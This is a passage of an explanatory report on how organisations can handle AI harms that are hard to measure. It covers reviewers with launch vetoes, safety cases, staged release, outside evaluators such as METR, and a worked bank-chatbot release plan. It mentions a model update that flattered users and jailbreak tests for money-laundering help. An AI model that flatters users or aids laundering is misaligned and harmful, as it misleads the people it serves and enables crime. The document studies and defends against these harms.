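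The case is strong evidence that a good score for one kind of safety can hide serious problems with another. It is weaker evidence that measuring injuries took effort away from process safety, because BP was also cutting costs. Merritt said that in 2004 BP's executives challenged their refineries to cut another 25% from the next year's budgets. She agreed when asked whether the findings came down to continued cost-cutting despite the warnings. BP might have neglected maintenance even if it had not measured injuries. Low injury rates may have contributed mainly by reassuring managers that they could cut budgets safely.

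Schools provide better evidence that high-stakes testing in some areas draws effort away from others. The economist Brian Jacob (2005) studied Chicago after it attached serious consequences to reading and mathematics tests in the 1990s. Scores in those subjects rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other Midwestern cities, and teachers shifted away from science and social studies. Pupils were tested in science and social studies too, but much less depended on the results. Organizations may therefore still neglect a harm they measure if a bad result has no consequences, as is the case for many harms that companies classify as quality problems.

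### Evidence from AI companies

No published study seems to have tracked how an AI company divides its staff and budget among harms before and after introducing a test. The available evidence fits the theory but shows only a correlation between how easy a harm is to measure and how much attention it gets. For example, companies have published little research on persuasion or on people's relationships with chatbots. They may have neglected these subjects because the harms are hard to measure, but they may also have expected no profit from them or kept the results private.

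Insider accounts also don't show that organizations neglect harms because they are hard to measure. OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud and child exploitation before they looked for psychological distress. Distress is harder to detect, but fraud and child exploitation are also crimes, which gave the company good reason to start with them. The developer's representative who told Reuel and colleagues why evaluations get done did not mention how easy a harm is to measure.

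Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, described the company's priorities more directly when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The multitask model can explain why safety would lose out to products, since revenue is easier to measure than safety, but so can an ordinary desire for revenue. Neither his account nor the others show that testing for one harm took resources away from work on an untested one.

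Branford and Kraft argue more broadly that benchmarks end up directing what the whole field works on. Laboratories that top a benchmark gain praise, citations, downloads and public trust, so researchers build systems that can compete on it. They stress that this can happen even if each person's choices are defensible. Their argument is plausible, but they don't measure how much research benchmarks divert from other topics.

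OpenAI's work on emotional reliance is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Its models improved quickly after the company wrote guides and tests for conversations involving such reliance. But during the same months, families were suing OpenAI and newspapers were reporting on users in crisis, so the tests may not have caused the improvement. The White House accord could provide better evidence. If, after January 2027, its signatories cut their work on harms not named in the accord and similar companies outside it did not, that would be a good reason to think the accord caused the cuts. Researchers would need to see the companies' budgets to check this.

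### The case for measuring anyway

Defenders of testing can reply that without a narrow test, there is often no check at all. Any company can say its model has a good character, and nobody can prove it wrong. xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty was a poor standard, but outsiders could see when xAI missed it. They can't check whether OpenAI has kept its much broader promise about personality.

The multitask model supports this reply more than people who cite it against testing usually admit. In the model, a fixed wage is best only if workers will do a reasonable amount without a reward. Suppose that, without a test, the safety team in the earlier example spent only 1 unit of effort on each harm and the rest on new features. It would prevent 2 units of harm, well below the 3.16 it prevents by working only on the tested harm. Whether a company should weaken its incentives therefore depends on how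 much its staff and managers care about safety when nobody is checking, which is hard for outsiders to know.

Measurement has also drawn attention to harms that companies were neglecting. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, followed up a public test of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The original test had shown that products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. By the second test, all three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of these women, respectively. The contrast suggests that publishing a company's error rates can push it to act, though Amazon and Kairos may also have improved,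 since there are no earlier figures for them.

After Texas City, too, part of the remedy was more measurement. BP had mistakenly used injury rates to judge the risk of an explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP's senior executives to use new indicators of safety performance and set up a better system for reporting incidents, but it did not ask the company to stop counting injuries. Twenty years later, the board counted the development and tracking of such indicators among the industry's significant advances, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*.

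A broad mandate also doesn't ensure that assessors look for harms a test would miss, because the company can often choose who interprets the mandate. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the White House accord requires independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls and agree on a narrow scope, and customers might mistake the favourable report for a general endorsement. The gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter requirements.

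Stricter definitions would make that kind of capture harder, but an auditor with an exact checklist has less reason to look at anything else. If regulators told the bank only to treat its customers fairly, it could hire a friendly firm to confirm that it does. If they instead limited errors in its chatbot's answers about fees to 1%, the bank would have to correct those answers, but it could still leave customers with valid complaints talking to the chatbot until they gave up.

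## How can an organization act on harms it cannot measure well?

The bank could start by admitting in writing that it doesn't know how many customers with valid complaints give up. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends this kind of record in its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organizations should measure the most significant risks first, document risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured", and consider how to track risks that have no metric yet.

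Entries should distinguish harms the organization could measure but does not from harms it cannot measure. Nobody has paid for a survey to count the bank's customers who give up, and an executive who read that could pay for one. But the bank could not learn from any survey whether a fraudster uses its chatbot for one innocent-looking step and another company's chatbot for the rest. Each entry should therefore give the reason for the gap, the person responsible for it and a date for reviewing it.

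Listing what a benchmark doesn't measure takes little effort, yet only about a third of safety benchmarks include such a list. MLCommons documented that the first version of its benchmark left out bias, so a buyer who reads the documentation knows to test for bias some other way. But a list alone may not protect anyone. BP's executives had received written warnings about the Texas City refinery before the explosion there, and the warnings didn't prevent it.

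### Reviewers who can stop a launch

A company can also appoint people to examine a product and let them hold it back even if no test has failed. NIST recommends that internal experts who did not build the system, or independent assessors, take part in regular assessments. In 2025, OpenAI promised that qualitative concerns could block a launch. The best evidence for this method is the update that led to the promise, which made the model flatter users. The Model Behavior team noticed a problem that the tests and user data had missed. But this is one case, and nobody has published how often OpenAI's testers disliked a version that turned out to be fine.

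Reviewers are inconsistent. Even the clinicians who graded OpenAI's mental health answers agreed only about three-quarters of the time. A company can partly compensate for this through the way it combines reviewers' opinions. Suppose three reviewers each independently notice a real problem 60% of the time and object to a good version 10% of the time.

| Who has to object | Bad versions stopped | Good versions stopped |
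|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 3% |

If any one of the three could reject a version, the company would lose more than a quarter of its good ones. But it would do little harm to let any one of them delay a release for three days while others take a closer look, and the company could require two objections to reject it. The figures depend on the reviewers not influencing each other, so each should write down an opinion before they meet and before anyone shows them how much users liked the new version.

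Commercial pressure is harder to deal with. OpenAI launched the flattering update despite its testers' doubts. A reviewer's veto is only advice if a product manager can cancel it. No procedure will stop a determined chief executive, but a company can make it uncomfortable to overrule a reviewer. It could require the executive who does so to sign a statement of the reviewer's concern and the reasons for going ahead, and send it to the directors. Reviewers should also not earn more when a product launches on time. Outsiders can ask how often a reviewer has stopped a release. If it has never happened in fifty releases, reviewers probably can't stop one in practice.

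### Safety cases

Safety engineers call the person who signs such a page the risk owner. The risk owner decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. That decision belongs in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and aviation, railways and other industries adopted them later. Companies that make health software for the National Health Service in England have had to submit them since 2013 (Sujan and Habli, 2023). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frontier safety frameworks.

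To write a safety case, a developer lists the hazards, decides how much risk is acceptable, explains what it did about each hazard, points to evidence that this worked, and states what risk remains. This is more demanding than showing that a product meets a technical standard. As *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* explains, the developer has to show that it has understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them sufficiently.

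Suppose the bank wants to argue that customers with valid complaints do no worse with the chatbot than they did on the telephone. The argument needs at least four steps:

1. The chatbot recognises a complaint.
2. It offers to transfer the customer to a person.
3. Somebody answers when the customer accepts.
4. Customers who stay with the chatbot get their money back as often as callers did.

The bank can test the first two steps in an afternoon by sending the chatbot a hundred complaints. Its telephone records cover the third. It has no evidence for the fourth, and had probably never noticed that it was assuming this. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, as saying that writing a safety case brings out assumptions, and judgements about acceptable risk, that people had left unstated.

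A safety case can also give false confidence. On 2 September 2006, the British reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official review, describes the aircraft's safety case in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The manufacturer wrote the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft took no part, and very few of them knew the document existed. It left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and was signed off during a PowerPoint session.

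Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases were generally written to prove that equipment was safe, when they should have been used to look for what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked the process and not the substance. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the organization write them itself with help from front-line staff. He still called the method invaluable. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes the evidence on whether safety cases save lives as inconclusive, because it is difficult to get enough data to isolate their effect.

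An organization can make a safety case less one-sided by looking for arguments against it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a systematic, written search for "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and describes a counter-case, which argues for the opposite of the main claim. At the bank, the complaints manager could write the counter-case that the chatbot leaves complaining customers worse off, and if she finds this easy, the bank isn't ready to launch it.

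Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have so far adopted the term "safety case" more than the method. In one template, for example, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results are enough. They also object that developers mostly write safety cases after development, arguing that they looked for problems and found none. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence.

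Some safety cases consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues mention sycophancy as a harm that such a narrow definition leaves out. A developer could write an excellent safety case about weapons without considering emotional dependence. A safety case only helps with a hard-to-measure harm if somebody lists that harm as a hazard.

### Staged release and monitoring

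Some problems appear only in real use. *Why digital health fails silently* reports that many serious failures of health software, such as staff selecting the wrong patient's record, become visible only after hospitals have started using it. OpenAI gives a similar reason for preferring to monitor manipulation after release. Monitoring finds harm only after it has happened, so a company that relies on it has to limit how many people get hurt before it reacts.

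In a staged release, a company gives a product to a small share of users first. It should decide in advance what results would lead it to release the product more widely or withdraw it. OpenAI ran a similar test of the flattering GPT-4o update on a small group, but the test mostly checked whether users liked the new version. In its own staged release, the bank would have to look for signs of harm.

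Suppose a fault harms one customer in every 1,000 conversations. One in ten of these customers reports it, two weeks after the conversation, and the bank withdraws the chatbot when it receives the fifth report. On average, the fifth customer to report the fault is the 50th customer harmed, and the fault harms more customers during the two weeks before that report arrives.

| Release | Harmed by the conversation behind the fifth report | Harmed while the report is on its way | Total | Days until withdrawal |
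|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 daily conversations | 50 | 700 | 750 | 15 |
| 5% of them | 50 | 35 | 85 | 34 |

The smaller release prevents almost 90% of the harm, and all the difference comes from the two-week delay. If customers reported the fault at once, about 50 people would be harmed either way, and the bank would only take longer to find the fault with the small release. To reduce that number, the bank has to learn of more cases. If it telephoned customers and learned of half the cases instead of a tenth, the fifth report would come from about the tenth person harmed.

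NIST recommends giving users a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and using their reports in later evaluations. Reports never cover everything, since a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain about it. The bank can estimate how many cases it misses by comparing two lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose that in one month customers report 40 complaints that led nowhere, branch staff record 50, and 10 are on both lists. The staff recorded a quarter of the cases that customers reported. If their 50 cases are also a quarter of the total, there were about 200 cases, and about 120 of them are on neither list.

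With so few cases on both lists, the true number could be anywhere from about 100 to 300. The estimate also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. But a customer who fills in a form is probably more likely to complain at a branch too, which would make 200 too low. Even so, 200 is a far better figure than the zero in the bank's current records.

A company must also be able to withdraw the product. NIST recommends deciding beforehand who can switch a system off and how. Withdrawal can be difficult if people have come to depend on the product, as some users did on GPT-4o, or if the previous version has the same fault. Harms that nobody can undo need a test or a reviewer before release, because it is unacceptable to wait for them to happen, even with monitoring in place.

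### Studying users over time

A staged release can also provide a comparison group for a study. OpenAI's month-long study of ChatGPT users could not show whether heavy use caused harm. The bank could get a clearer answer to its own question by randomly assigning customers with complaints to the chatbot or a person. It might send 2,000 customers to each, then ask all of them three months later whether the bank had settled their complaint. If 65% of the chatbot group and 70% of the other group said yes, the difference would be 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. That would be good evidence that the chatbot is worse than a person at getting complaints settled, even if every answer it gave was correct.

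Such studies can fail because the customers the bank most needs to hear from, those angry enough to close their accounts, may not answer its questions. NIST also recommends protecting participants, so the bank should not randomly assign people to a version it has good reason to think will harm them.

The model may also change during a long study. If the supplier updates it every two weeks, a two-year study of whether junior advisers lose their skills will cover about 50 versions, most of which the bank will no longer be using when the results arrive. The bank should therefore study features that are likely to last, such as whether advisers have to attempt an answer before they can ask the chatbot.

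### Outside evaluators

A company can withhold a study it dislikes, which is one reason to let outsiders examine its internal evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how tests go wrong. It also says they need independence, so they should not own shares in the company. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models.

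Earlier reviews show that outsiders can find weaknesses in an organization's evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support a strong conclusion. It agreed with Anthropic only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier risk report, it asked for more non-public evidence, and both Anthropic's report and METR's review changed as a result.

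Access also let METR compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a best estimate just below 2 and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was accurate, but readers would probably have imagined a lower number.

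The public still has to take much of METR's work on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped rival developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a useful precaution because it at least lets readers know how much they are missing.

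Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies. An auditor needs clear claims to check and settled methods for checking them, and neither exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Much the same could be said of emotional dependence. For now, an outside evaluator is more like an investigator than an auditor, and needs time, broad access and permission to report things the company didn't ask about.

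### From weak evidence to a better test

METR's assessment is also a good example of how to report an uncertain number. Anthropic has an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that progress was probably about twice as fast, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Giving these ranges, rather than only 1.9, shows readers that the speed-up is much more certain than its size.

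The bank could combine several weak signs to find complaints that lead nowhere. Suppose that this happens in 5% of the complaint conversations it records as resolved. There are three signs: the customer repeats a question, asks for a person without getting one, or contacts the bank again within a month. Each appears in 60% of the failed conversations and 20% of the others, so each one triples the odds that a conversation failed:

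odds with all three signs = (5 ÷ 95) × 3 × 3 × 3 ≈ 1.42

This is a probability of about 59%, compared with 14% for one sign alone. However, the calculation assumes the signs are independent, and a frustrated customer is likely to show several at once, so the true figure is probably lower. The bank should check by phoning some of these customers. If 30 out of 50 say they gave up, it can report that roughly 45% to 75% of such conversations failed. That range is wide, but good enough to decide whether to change the chatbot.

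A severity scale also needs reasons. Yu and colleagues found that only 14 of the 36 safety benchmarks that grade severity justify their levels, for instance with earlier research or an industry standard. Others rely on the designers' own judgement or labels from a language model, or give no reason. The bank could base its levels on whether it can put the harm right:

- Level 1: the customer loses time.
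- Level 2: the customer loses money that the bank can refund in full.
- Level 3: the loss causes other harm before the refund arrives, such as missed rent.
- Level 4: nobody can undo the harm.

These numbers only rank harms. Level 4 isn't twice as bad as level 2, so the bank should not average the levels. It should also label its test results "observed frequency" rather than "probability", as Yu and colleagues recommend, because readers can easily mistake a share of test prompts for the chance of harm in real use.

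### A new release review for the bank

The bank now begins its review with a meeting of people from complaints, the branches, security and the legal department, rather than with the tests it already had. They list the harms they worry about before seeing the supplier's tests, and give each harm a severity level with a reason.

They then decide how to handle each harm. If the bank can test a property before release that closely tracks the harm, it sets a pass mark. If it can't, but an experienced person would recognise the harm when reading conversations, it appoints reviewers. The bank monitors harms that appear only in use, provided it can put them right, and runs studies of harms that develop slowly. It records the rest on a list of untested harms.

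| Harm | Treatment | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $50 | Pass mark | The payment software rejects every attempt |
| Leaks of customers' data | Pass mark | No leaks in 3,000 attempts |
| Help with money laundering | Pass mark and reviewer | At most 10 successes in 1,000 jailbreaks, and none that the head of financial crime considers usable |
| Wrong fees | Pass mark | At most 3% wrong, and no errors in 300 questions where a mistake could cost over $1,000 |
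| Describing accounts too favourably | Reviewers | One of three can delay the release, two can reject it |
| Complaints that lead nowhere | Reviewer and monitoring | The complaints manager writes a counter-case; the bank telephones customers after release |
| Advisers losing their skills | Study | Test advisers every six months |
| Fraud split between several AI products | Untested | Rely on existing checks of payments |

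The bank now has a pass mark for wrong fees that can stop a release, with a stricter rule for expensive mistakes. It has dropped the test for system prompt leaks because the refund limits are now in the payment software, so a leak would do little harm. The pass marks are still somewhat arbitrary, since nobody can prove that 10 jailbreaks in 1,000 are acceptable and 11 are not. The bank therefore writes down why it chose each number and reconsiders the number once a year.

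Everyone signs the rules before the results come in. If the chatbot passes, the bank gives it to a random 5% of customers for five weeks. Meanwhile, staff phone customers who had complaints and compare those who used the chatbot with those who spoke to a person. If the chatbot's customers settle their complaints clearly less often, the bank sends all complaints to people again but lets the chatbot keep answering questions about fees. A partial withdrawal is easier for a manager to order than a complete one.

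The directors receive the safety and quality results in one report, so they don't have to ask for the quality results separately. The report includes any objection that an executive overruled and names the executive. All this takes more staff time than resending 1,000 prompts, and a small bank may not be able to afford the study of its advisers. In that case, it should move the study to the untested list and give cost as the reason.

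The list of untested harms goes on the first page. One entry might read: "We have not checked whether customers who speak little English give up on complaints more often. We could check this by telephone, but have not yet hired interpreters. The complaints manager will decide by 1 March whether to hire them."
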